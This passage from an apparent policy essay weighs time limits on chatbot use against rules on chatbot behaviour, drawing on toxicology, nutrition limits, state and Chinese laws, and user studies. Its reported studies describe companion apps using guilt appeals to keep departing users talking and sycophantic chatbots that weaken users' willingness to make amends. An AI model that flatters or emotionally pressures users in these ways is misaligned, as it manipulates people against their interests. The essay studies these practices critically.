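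The comment stage takes about a year or longer, which would be a serious problem for chatbots because, unlike decibels, they change from year to year. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. By the time a panel had finalized a 60-minute limit, people could be using a noticeably different product. The panel would have to retest new models regularly or tie the limit to how the chatbot behaves.

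### Safety factors made for poisons

Nobody would adopt a limit of 36 seconds. Dividing by large factors works poorly here partly because a day has only 24 hours, while chemical concentrations can vary a millionfold. Even if people could talk to a chatbot around the clock with no detectable effect, a total factor of 100 would allow only 14.4 minutes a day. With the same factor, California's two-hour limit would require a point of departure of 200 hours a day.

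Occupational toxicologists avoid this because they divide the concentration in the air and keep the length of the working day the same. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be to divide the strength of its behaviour, but that does not work well either, because dividing by ten makes sense only on a scale where zero means none of the behaviour. The scale in Kirk and colleagues' experiment runs from −1 to +1, with the unmodified model at 0. A tenth of 0.5 is 0.05, which gives a model close to the unmodified one, not one that is a tenth as warm as the model at 0.5.

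Toxicologists do not always use factors of ten. Paustenbach and colleagues say that the TLV committee often used a factor of 3, and only one or two factors in all, although it rarely stated them. For methyl ethyl ketone, a solvent, EPA divided 2,978 milligrams per cubic metre by 3,000 to get about 1. Paustenbach and colleagues call that margin excessive, given how much toxicologists already knew about the solvent, including from studies of workers. They also think that the slope of the curve, where it is known, should influence the factor. If harm falls sharply just below the point of departure, a small margin greatly reduces the risk.

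With a single factor of 3, the invented limit becomes 20 minutes. The same experiment can therefore support limits from 36 seconds to 20 minutes, a roughly 33-fold range, depending on a choice of factors that the experiment did not test. The best reason to run longer trials and collect data on sensitive users is that a panel could use the results to narrow that range.

The default factors are also based on the assumption that setting a limit too low does little harm. If a solvent limit is overcautious, the employer spends more on ventilation and the worker loses nothing by breathing less solvent. But an overcautious chatbot limit could take away something the user values or even benefits from.

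### A recommended intake and an upper level

Nutritionists deal with substances that people need in small amounts and that harm them in large ones. They publish a recommended intake, which meets the needs of nearly all healthy people, and a tolerable upper level, the most that nearly everyone can be expected to take daily without harm. For zinc, the US Institute of Medicine recommends 11 milligrams a day for men and sets the upper level at 40 for all adults. It calculated the upper level by dividing 60 milligrams, a dose that interfered with the body's use of copper, by only 1.5. Dividing by 100 would have given a limit of 0.6 milligrams, and anyone who kept to it would have become zinc-deficient.

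With the zinc factor, the invented chatbot limit is 40 minutes, which at least looks like a rule someone might follow. Nutrition limits can also cover only some forms of a nutrient. The US upper level for magnesium, for example, applies to supplements and medicines but not food. A chatbot limit could similarly apply to companionship but not homework, which would answer TechNet's objection about the 17-year-old if software could tell the two apart.

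The comparison with nutrients is much weaker for the recommended intake. People fall ill without enough zinc, but nobody has established a minimum need for chatbot conversation. People need company, and most can get it elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of use brought brief lifts in mood but no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. That counts against a recommended intake for the general public, though it provides little evidence about people who are severely isolated.

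Isolated people are also the hardest case for the nutrient model. The gap between 11 and 40 milligrams lets nearly every man eat enough zinc without eating too much. But a housebound person with nobody to call might both benefit most from a chatbot and be the most likely to become dependent on it. Any limit that allowed enough use to help that person could also allow enough to harm them.

Caffeine may be a closer match. Nobody needs it, but many people enjoy it, and the European Food Safety Authority advises that healthy adults can have up to about 400 milligrams a day, with no recommended minimum. A chatbot panel could also set only an upper limit. To choose a safety factor, it would still have to consider what users lose if the limit is too low, as nutritionists do, because the default tenfold factors don't account for that loss.

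### Who would set the limit, and from whose data

Calculating a limit requires records of who talks to chatbots and for how long, and the chatbot companies hold those records. Chemical manufacturers once held evidence used to set workplace exposure limits. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) reviews ACGIH's published justifications for just under 600 substances. Unpublished company information had been important for 89 of them and was the only evidence for another 15. When health officials asked 17 companies for the material, nine sent old documents or comments, and most of the evidence no longer existed in a form that outsiders could check.

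Some of the evidence behind the limits was very thin. In January 1968, the TLV committee was considering stricter limits for two lead compounds used in petrol. On 1 April, a DuPont employee reported, apparently by telephone, that workers exposed above the existing limit had nearly normal lead levels in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and raised both limits. In another case, a DuPont study of six rats appeared in ACGIH's documentation with the result that none had died, but without the finding that all six had shrunken testicles. Castleman and Ziem could not tell whether DuPont had told the committee about that finding.

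Company staff also drafted the justifications for limits on their own employers' products. From the early 1970s, Theodore Torkelson, a Dow toxicologist, had the main responsibility for vinyl chloride, which Dow made. In 1966 the committee had proposed cutting its limit from 500 parts per million to 50, largely because of Torkelson's published animal tests, but it delayed after industry objected and Torkelson advised waiting. Another Dow toxicologist had written privately in 1959 that 500 parts per million would cause "rather appreciable injury", according to *Vinyl Chloride*, a case study of how manufacturers suppressed data. Manufacturers learned in late 1972 that the gas caused cancer in animals at 250 parts per million, but did not tell officials when they met in summer 1973. The public learned of the danger in 1974, after workers had died.

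Herbert Stokinger, who chaired the TLV committee for years, defended the TLVs by arguing that companies had a duty to test their own products because government could not test them all. That was a fair description of the time, since no federal agency regulated hazards in general industry until 1971. He also said that nobody had been seriously harmed at exposures within the TLVs. Paustenbach and colleagues make the more modest claim that exposure limits have spared millions of people from serious effects, and they judge the early committee's methods reasonable even by modern standards. Ernest Mastromatteo, a later chair, said that the values came from published science, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 limits that had no published evidence behind them.

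Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested the defence against the studies that ACGIH itself had cited. Among people exposed at or below the 1976 limits, 17% had suffered the effects that the limits were meant to prevent, and for the 1986 limits the figure was 14%. These percentages are rough because many of the groups contained only about ten people. Some of the effects were also no worse than a sore throat. But the limits tracked workplace exposures far more closely than the rate of harm, and Roach and Rappaport concluded that these TLVs reflected what industry thought it could achieve. A chatbot limit drawn mainly from company logs could likewise settle at a level that most customers already stay under.

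ACGIH did change its practices, though slowly. In *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) complained that ACGIH had deleted the references to unpublished company data without reviewing the limits that depended on them. ACGIH's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2000) requires members and consultants to declare their financial ties in writing, and they may have to stand aside or resign over them. But the declarations are confidential, and the committees deliberate in private. ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2022) also requires most members of the committee for physical agents, such as noise, to come from universities or government.

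Companies may also want an official limit to protect themselves from lawsuits. In 1935, American industrialists planned dust standards that would "act as a defense against personal injury suits", and Castleman and Ziem describe later defendants using the TLVs this way. A chatbot company facing a lawsuit like the Raine family's could argue that the user had stayed within a scientifically approved limit. This defence would work better the more scientific the limit looked, even if the number depended mostly on a panel's choice of safety factor.

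Chatbot companies' logs record minutes and messages, but not whether the user has become lonelier or stopped seeing friends. Outside researchers can ask about those things, but without the logs they depend on volunteers' memories of how long they talked. A usable dose-response curve would need both kinds of data for the same people, with their consent. Neither SB 1119 as signed nor China's reporting rules would give researchers that combination.

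Different bodies could reasonably review the evidence and choose the limit. Castleman and Ziem pointed to Norway, where authorities treated reviewing the evidence as a scientific task and choosing the limit as a political one. They wanted financially interested parties excluded from the deliberations, the underlying data made public, and exposed workers involved in the decision. ACGIH (2002) also says that governments should not turn TLVs into legal standards without analysing other factors. For chatbots, an independent panel could publish the harm it expects at 30 minutes, one hour and two hours a day, and what users would lose at each limit. A legislature could then choose a limit after hearing from teenagers, parents and adults who use chatbots for company.

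## The case for restricting chatbot behaviour instead of time

An hour limit, even one calculated from dose-response data, restricts how long people use a chatbot without changing how it behaves. Some researchers and lawmakers would restrict the behaviour instead, because they think the harm comes mainly from what a chatbot does, such as flattering a user who is in the wrong or pleading with one who wants to leave. If they are right, an hour limit would not prevent the damage a chatbot can do in the first ten minutes, and it may be unnecessary for a chatbot that doesn't behave this way.

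### The hierarchy of controls

Occupational hygienists have a standard argument for changing the product first. Their hierarchy of controls, which NIOSH promotes, ranks five kinds of protection from most to least reliable. The lower a control ranks, the more it depends on people doing the right thing every day. For a noisy compressor, the best control is elimination (reorganising the work so that nobody needs a compressor), followed by substitution (buying a quieter one) and engineering controls (enclosing it). Administrative controls, such as rotating workers so that each spends less time nearby, rank fourth, and earplugs rank last.

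An hour limit is an administrative control, like rotating workers between jobs to limit their exposure to a hazard. It fails if the operator gets the user's age wrong or the user opens a second app. A rule about how chatbots behave would still protect that user, as long as the companies behind both apps comply.

The ranking helps only if hygienists have identified the right hazard. A company can remove flattery by retraining the model, but if the hazard is time away from other people, a less flattering chatbot may not reduce it, and a time limit is the more direct control.

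Making users feel guilty for leaving is probably the easiest behaviour to eliminate. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested the six most-downloaded companion apps. In 1,200 conversations, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. About four in ten replies to the goodbye used a manipulative tactic, such as a guilt appeal ("You're leaving already?") or a hint at something the user would miss. Five of the six apps did this, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), so a companion app can evidently operate without such tactics.

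In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low base, since people normally write little after saying goodbye. But De Freitas told the Gazette that the tactics worked after only about five minutes of conversation, long before any hour limit would apply.

Simulated emotion is related to guilt about leaving, because a chatbot can make users feel that guilt only if it seems to have feelings they could hurt. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes companions that appear to need care as well as give it, so users feel responsible for them. The evidence of lasting harm is weaker for simulated emotion, since a month of exposure to relationship-seeking chatbots had no discernible effect on emotional or social health in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

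Push notifications have even less evidence against them. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*, summarises a review of eight chatbots' interfaces in which researchers identified notifications and agreeable replies as possible routes to addiction. They inferred this from earlier research on dopamine and social media and did not measure it in chatbot users. However, switching notifications off by default would inconvenience users very little, so it may not need much evidence to justify it.

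### Flattery on a fixed schedule

The evidence is strongest for restricting sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults. They built all their chatbots from the same version of GPT-4o. They instructed the sycophantic one to agree with users and support their views. For the neutral one, they used a second pass through the model to remove validating language from each reply. A company could make the same kind of substitution. A challenging version, used in the last two studies, questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.

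The first study asked 228 people what they wanted from a chatbot and from someone close to them when they needed advice. They valued emotional support more from people than from chatbots (d = 0.77). The same was true of esteem support, which means validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

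In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot. People given a sycophantic chatbot rated it higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73) than people given a neutral one, but not for information. The sycophantic chatbot therefore supplied what people mostly look for in friends and family.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in, but talked to a chatbot first. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

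The fourth study lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and analysed 1,364 of them. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations each, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The main results compare the sycophantic group with the neutral one:

| Outcome after or during three weeks | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
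|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot for advice | 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale (d = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (d = −0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (d = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (d = 0.01) |

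These effects are small. With a d of 0.20, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The sycophantic chatbot also did not change people's general mood compared with the others. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. That is fair, but they chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery was most likely to make a difference, so flattery's effect could be weaker in ordinary conversation.

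The researchers think satisfaction fell because people compared the chatbot with their friends. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points. The gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction, but the researchers did not randomise it, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop.

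All three chatbot groups had four conversations a week, each 7 to 20 turns long. A rule that counted conversations would have treated the groups identically, yet one of them ended up less satisfied with its social life. The chatbot's behaviour must have caused that difference, either directly or by keeping people talking a little longer within the 20-turn cap.

These results don't show that time is harmless, because everyone in the study had the same schedule. Similarly, an experiment that exposed workers to different noise levels for the same four hours couldn't show whether longer exposure does more harm. The results also don't show that the neutral chatbot is safe. The group without a chatbot answered only the opening and closing surveys, so it provides little evidence about outcomes that the researchers tracked weekly, including social satisfaction.

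### Apologies after a few messages

The sycophancy study quoted by California's Assembly privacy committee looked at single conversations. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues; final version in *Science*, March 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives in an eight-turn chat.

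In the imagined disputes, the endorsing replies made people 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, and 62% and 43% more convinced that they were right. In the live chats, they made people 10% less willing to repair the relationship and 25% more convinced that they were right. The effects were smallest in the live chats, which are closest to real use. But eight turns take only minutes, so a one-hour session limit would not have cut those chats short.

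Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them. Neither change significantly altered the effect of sycophancy on people's judgement or their willingness to make amends. A law that made chatbots sound colder or label themselves as machines would therefore probably not reduce this harm. This supports the hygienists' preference for removing a hazard over warning people about it, at least for sycophancy.

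These experiments compared flattering replies with critical ones, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Criticism, not flattery, may account for some of the gap between the groups. Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional study of 1,099 people with a neutral chatbot as the comparison. After one conversation, the sycophantic version had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Willingness to apologise is a different outcome, so the results do not contradict each other. But a ban on flattery might have a smaller effect than Cheng and colleagues' figures suggest, since a chatbot can stop flattering people without telling them that they are wrong.

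### Laws against flattery and claimed emotion

New York has gone furthest in regulating behaviour. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 and sets no limit on hours. Some of the bans are uncontroversial, such as those on promoting suicide or producing sexual material. Others affect the core of what companion apps sell. Operators may not let a chatbot suggest that it has human emotions, claim a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, or engage in "flattery or sycophancy". Making users feel guilty for leaving would presumably count as an emotional appeal. Push notifications are not on the list, so those without any of the banned features remain legal.

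The law covers general assistants as well as companion apps, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. Operators must also withhold the banned features from adults until they have checked those users' ages, and a user's own word is not enough. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Courts could also order a company to shut down the chatbot or destroy data, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

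California's SB 1119 combines behavioural rules with its time limits. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, operators must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from giving a child praise that is "disproportionate to the context" or claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion. They must also take such measures to stop it from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Together with having notifications off by default, these rules address all four of the behaviours discussed above. Operators must also assess the risks before release and submit to independent audits.

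China's rules also protect adults. The measures that took effect in July 2026 prohibit providers from inducing emotional dependency or addiction, undermining users' real-world relationships, or acting to "excessively cater to users" (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). The same article quotes Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, who wants supporting standards. Providers will need them to know what counts as "excessively" catering to users.

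Behavioural rules are already common in other American states. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that ten of the twelve laws passed by September gave minors extra protection, generally including reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. Connecticut's stricter law forbids offering minors a chatbot if the provider could reasonably foresee that it was capable of certain harmful interactions.

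### Defining and auditing flattery

A time limit is much easier to define than a ban on flattery. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a child confides something painful and the chatbot replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that," the reply could be encouragement or illegal flattery, and New York's law offers no test for telling them apart. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says such vagueness could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools.

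The legislature did remove one very broad provision, a ban on first-person pronouns, before the bill was signed. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version, the Business Council of New York State objected that the ban would catch a shopping assistant that reported, "I found three options for you."

It does restrict memory in a way that could backfire. It bars chatbots from using health or personal information that a child disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier disclosure to warn the child. The rule's benefit is also doubtful, because Kirk and colleagues found mostly null effects of memory of past chats, and people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt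 increasingly understood by chatbots without memory.

However, auditors can measure some kinds of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and used another language model to count how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They propose running such audits before models are released. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of their answers to general requests for advice, so a sensible standard would allow some endorsement. A regulator could define "excessive" as a fixed margin above the human rate, much as a toxicologist defines harm as a fixed change from the background level. The audit would still miss other forms of flattery, and a model might behave better on test questions than with a distressed teenager.

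An audit also measures how often a chatbot produces banned outputs, while New York's definition applies to a feature that produces one "at any point" in an interaction. Language models generate text partly at random, so no company can promise a rate of zero. If a chatbot answered 100,000 messages a day from minors in New York and flattered them in one reply per thousand, it would produce 100 banned outputs a day. If each one counted as a separate violation, which the law leaves unclear, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day.

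California's "reasonable measures" standard is less strict than New York's. It gives a company a process to cite when something goes wrong, but also makes it easier to do the paperwork and change little. The Californian wording seems better suited to flattery, where a single lapse does little damage. New York's stricter approach makes more sense for replies that encourage suicide, since one could be fatal.

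### When users want the flattery

In the last of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, a separate group of 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

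Cheng and colleagues also found that people were drawn to sycophantic replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality and being 13% more likely to say that they would return. They want regulation partly because a company that made its chatbot more candid might lose customers to one that did not. But this preference is also a reason to expect users to evade restrictions, either by asking a chatbot to take their side or by moving to a provider outside the law's reach. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough.

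The objection is much weaker against a ban on chatbots making users feel guilty for leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found that people stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and that the tactics made them more inclined to abandon the app, so a ban would take away little that users value. Lawmakers need stronger evidence of harm to justify banning sycophancy, especially for adults, because most people in the sycophancy study preferred it.

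### A mild chatbot used all day

On the evidence of the three-week study, restricting a chatbot's behaviour is a poor way to stop it from displacing time with other people, since even a neutral chatbot can take up an evening. People who used the sycophantic version spent about as much time with others as people who used the neutral one. If four conversations a week displaced any social time, removing the flattery did not restore it, though heavier use might produce a difference. A behavioural rule may still help a little by removing tactics that keep people from leaving, which would shorten some sessions without a timer.

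Limits on behaviour and time can be combined, because many behavioural rules limit intensity, meaning how strongly a chatbot shows the suspected harmful behaviour at a given moment. In the formula C × tⁿ = k, where C is intensity and t is time, a rule against excessive flattery lowers C and an hour limit lowers t. NIOSH's noise limit already works this way, allowing less exposure time at higher noise levels.

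New York's wording resembles ACGIH's ceilings for fast-acting chemicals. China's ban on "excessive" catering is closer to an ordinary exposure limit because it allows some catering, although nobody has defined "excessive" numerically.

SB 1119 restricts both chatbot behaviour and time, and the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), a co-author of the bill, presented time limits and measures against sycophancy as parts of one package. But the default limit is two hours a day whether a chatbot barely flatters children or only just passes its audit. A combined rule could allow more time with chatbots that scored well, which would reward companies for improving them.

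To write that rule, regulators would need to know how much extra time to allow for a given reduction in flattery. Halving the intensity of flattery doubles the allowed time if n is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if n is 2. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of three chatbots can't be used to estimate n, because everyone who used them had the same schedule. Researchers would have to vary both flattery and hours of use in the same trial.

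## The case against any general limit

Neither California's law nor China's is designed to cap how long an adult may talk to a chatbot. Opponents of general limits want to keep it that way, and some also oppose legal caps on children's hours. They cite trials in which AI companions relieved loneliness, and others in which users suffered no measurable harm. They also object to metering private conversations, even if scientists agreed on a limit.

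### Relief from loneliness

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from Julian De Freitas, who has also criticised the industry. Before he documented companion apps' guilt-inducing farewells, he led a set of studies on whether such apps make people less lonely, an idea that came from an interview in which Replika's chief executive and her investors said the apps did. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with chatbots they had built.

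In one experiment, paid online participants spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, using YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. It did not change significantly with YouTube, and it rose among people who did nothing. The groups had only 37 to 58 people each, partly because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, but the results held with them included.

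A second experiment lasted a week. Among those who finished, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes every day and 362 only reported how lonely they felt. The chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). The relief probably did not last until the next day. On two days around the middle of the week, the group without a chatbot scored 35.0 and 33.1, so the chatbot users began their conversations at least as lonely as that group.

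De Freitas and colleagues also studied why the conversations helped, by giving 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant by 2.1, while a basic tool for grammar and arithmetic made no significant difference. People felt more heard by the companion than by the assistant (71 versus 25 out of 100), and this accounted statistically for most of the companion's advantage.

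That result counts against extending New York's ban on claimed emotion to adults, because some of the behaviour the ban targets may be what comforts people. It counts less against a ban on flattery, because Cheng and colleagues found that changing a chatbot's tone did not alter the effects of its sycophancy. A company could therefore plausibly remove the flattery and keep the warmth.

These experiments have a more basic weakness as an argument against hour limits. Everyone used the chatbot for 15 minutes a day, an eighth of what California allows a child by default. The results count heavily against a cap of 36 seconds or six minutes, but a two-hour cap would not have shortened any of these conversations. To show that a two-hour cap does harm, its opponents would need evidence that people benefit from a third or fourth hour.

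### Users who credit a companion with saving their lives

Existing users report much larger benefits in surveys, though this evidence is weaker. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard scale, 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Thirty wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the others, 23% said Replika had encouraged their contact with people, 8% said it had displaced that contact, and the rest did not say.

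The survey had no comparison group and missed anyone who had stopped using the app within a month. Replika also referred users who typed certain words about suicide or abuse to crisis lines, so the referral may have helped some people more than the companionship did. Maples and colleagues warn about selection bias and ask for further study before anyone draws conclusions.

Still, these thirty reports are evidence of about the same strength as the deaths that California's committees listed. In both cases, someone close to the events believes a chatbot changed the outcome, and nobody can check what would have happened without it. A legislature that counts the deaths as evidence should also count the reports.

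### Three weeks of Replika or word games

De Freitas and colleagues measured feelings just after a conversation. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) looked for effects on people's wider social lives. They randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the study.

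On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness, social health (measured by a questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging) or how people thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the word-game group, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the study. The temporary difference could mean that chatting made people keener to see others, or that it left them wanting more company and support than it provided.

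Participants differed in how human-like they thought Replika was, which Guingrich and Graziano measured by asking questions such as whether it was conscious and whether it could feel pain or love. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see it as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships (0.52), which they mostly considered good. But seeing Replika as human-like did not predict their scores on the social health questionnaire, so they may have been describing an impression more than a change. Guingrich and Graziano consider the pattern a possible cause for concern because it suggests that people who badly want company are more open to a chatbot's influence, good or bad.

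The trial also gives some evidence that companions are not unusually addictive. In a follow-up survey four weeks after it ended, 22% of respondents in the Replika group said they had kept using the chatbot, compared with 62% in the word-game group who had kept playing. However, the participants had not sought out a companion. Someone who downloads Replika because they are lonely may find it much harder to stop using it.

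The null results also don't rule out a small average harm. With about 78 people in each group, a trial like this would detect an effect of d = 0.20 only about a quarter of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction of that size with sycophantic chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano's results make a large average harm from ten minutes a day unlikely, but they provide no evidence about the effects of two hours a day.

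### An adult's own time

The argument from liberty applies even if chatbots aren't good for people. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain adults against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. Adults can spend six hours a day watching television or playing chess without officials checking whether it makes them lonelier. On this view, they are also entitled to spend the evening with a chatbot, even if doing so is a mistake.

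Workplace limits are a poor precedent for overriding that choice, because they restrict employers. A worker often cannot refuse a noisy job without losing their wages, so the law makes the employer reduce the noise. NIOSH's 85-decibel limit does not stop the same worker from going to a loud concert. Someone who opens a companion app at home seems more like the concertgoer than the worker. This is probably the most serious objection to borrowing the methods of occupational health, since better data would not resolve it.

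When a chatbot pleads with its users to stay, their choice to keep talking may not be free. That is a reason to ban the manipulation, but it less clearly justifies capping the hours of people who haven't been manipulated. Supporters of a limit can also point out that most countries already make drivers wear seat belts for their own good. But a seat belt barely inconveniences the driver, while people who talk to a chatbot for four hours presumably value at least some of that time.

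The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that takes funding from technology companies, opposes legal time limits even for children. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (August 2026) called government time caps "a blunt mandate that undermines parental authority". It argued that children would evade them with extra accounts and that courts might strike them down as restrictions on speech. ITIF accepts that recent deaths show a need for some regulation. It wants companies to offer parents optional time limits and Congress to pay for more research.

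The point about parents is weaker against California's limits, which parents can change, than against a fixed cap. ITIF also objects to comparisons with tobacco and alcohol, arguing that cigarettes harm children whatever the brand, whereas chatbots differ from one another. That is true, but it is also the main reason to regulate how chatbots behave, and ITIF opposes restrictions on sycophancy too. It cites users' preference for sycophantic models as a reason not to restrict them, while Cheng and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from that preference.

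### What a meter would record

To enforce a time limit, a company has to know who is talking, for how long and, if the limit covers only minors, how old they are. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks that such knowledge is dangerous in itself. The EFF represents technology users in court and campaigns against most kinds of age checks, so it is a committed opponent of these bills, but it has less commercial interest in the outcome than a body that chatbot companies help to fund.

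The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes the CHATBOT Act, which would require family accounts for children under 13. The accounts would have time and memory limits because long conversations raise the risk of "chatbot drift", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). EFF's letter to the committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), focused on a different feature, which would give parents a full record of a teenager's conversations. EFF warned that these records would attract hackers, identity thieves and people bringing lawsuits. It also argued that adults would have to prove their age with identity documents or face scans, and noted that thieves have already breached several age-verification companies.

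A simple timer intrudes little on privacy, since a company can add up the minutes without reading any conversations. More accurate limits would intrude more. Companies would have to share users' identities with one another to stop people from moving to a second app. Software would have to analyse what people say in order to exempt homework or count flattering conversations more heavily than neutral ones. An accurate limit would therefore involve monitoring some of the most private conversations people have, whereas a noise dosimeter records how loud a factory is and reveals almost nothing about the worker.

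Software on the user's phone could do some of this analysis and report only a total. That would reduce the risk, although users would still have to trust whoever wrote the software. EFF would prefer a general privacy law that protects adults and children alike, so companies would not need to know anyone's age.

### People with nobody else to talk to

A limit would be hardest on people who have no other company. Some of the 59 Replika users in *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* were in that position when they started. A 22-year-old man had been alone in hospital, and four people were trying to make up for contact they had lost because illness limited their mobility. If a limit stopped people like these from spending a third hour with a chatbot, they might spend that hour alone, and a sudden cut-off could itself cause distress.

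Lawmakers could write an exemption for isolated people, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies. A housebound user might need to send a company medical records to keep talking to its chatbot. A default that any adult could switch off would avoid this, but it would be closer to a reminder than a limit.

The comfort chatbots provide may also contribute to isolation. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026), a review of research on AI and well-being, found that most of the demonstrated benefits are short-term. It cites a 12-month study in which heavier chatbot use predicted a later decline in people's sense of connection, and a weaker sense of connection predicted heavier use. If that pattern is causal, a chatbot could relieve an isolated person's loneliness every evening and still leave them more isolated by the end of the year. However, the study did not assign people to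 use chatbots, so something else in their lives may have caused both changes.

### The two-hour rule that paediatricians dropped

Opponents of limits have a precedent in children's screen time. In 2013, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to limit children aged 2 and over, including teenagers, to two hours a day. In 2016, the academy set a one-hour limit for children aged 2 to 5 but dropped the cap for older children (Ruston, 2016). Megan Moreno, who wrote the policy for older children, told Seattle Children's, where she did her research, that there was no evidence for a "one-size fits all approach to media use".

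Two large analyses of teenagers soon supported that decision. *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2017) compared screen use and well-being among about 120,000 English 15-year-olds. Moderate users reported higher well-being than those who used screens very little. On weekdays, well-being began to fall after roughly 1 hour 40 minutes of video games or two hours on a smartphone, but only after more than four hours on a computer. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers in Britain and the United States. Technology use had a slightly more negative association with well-being than eating potatoes did, and it accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

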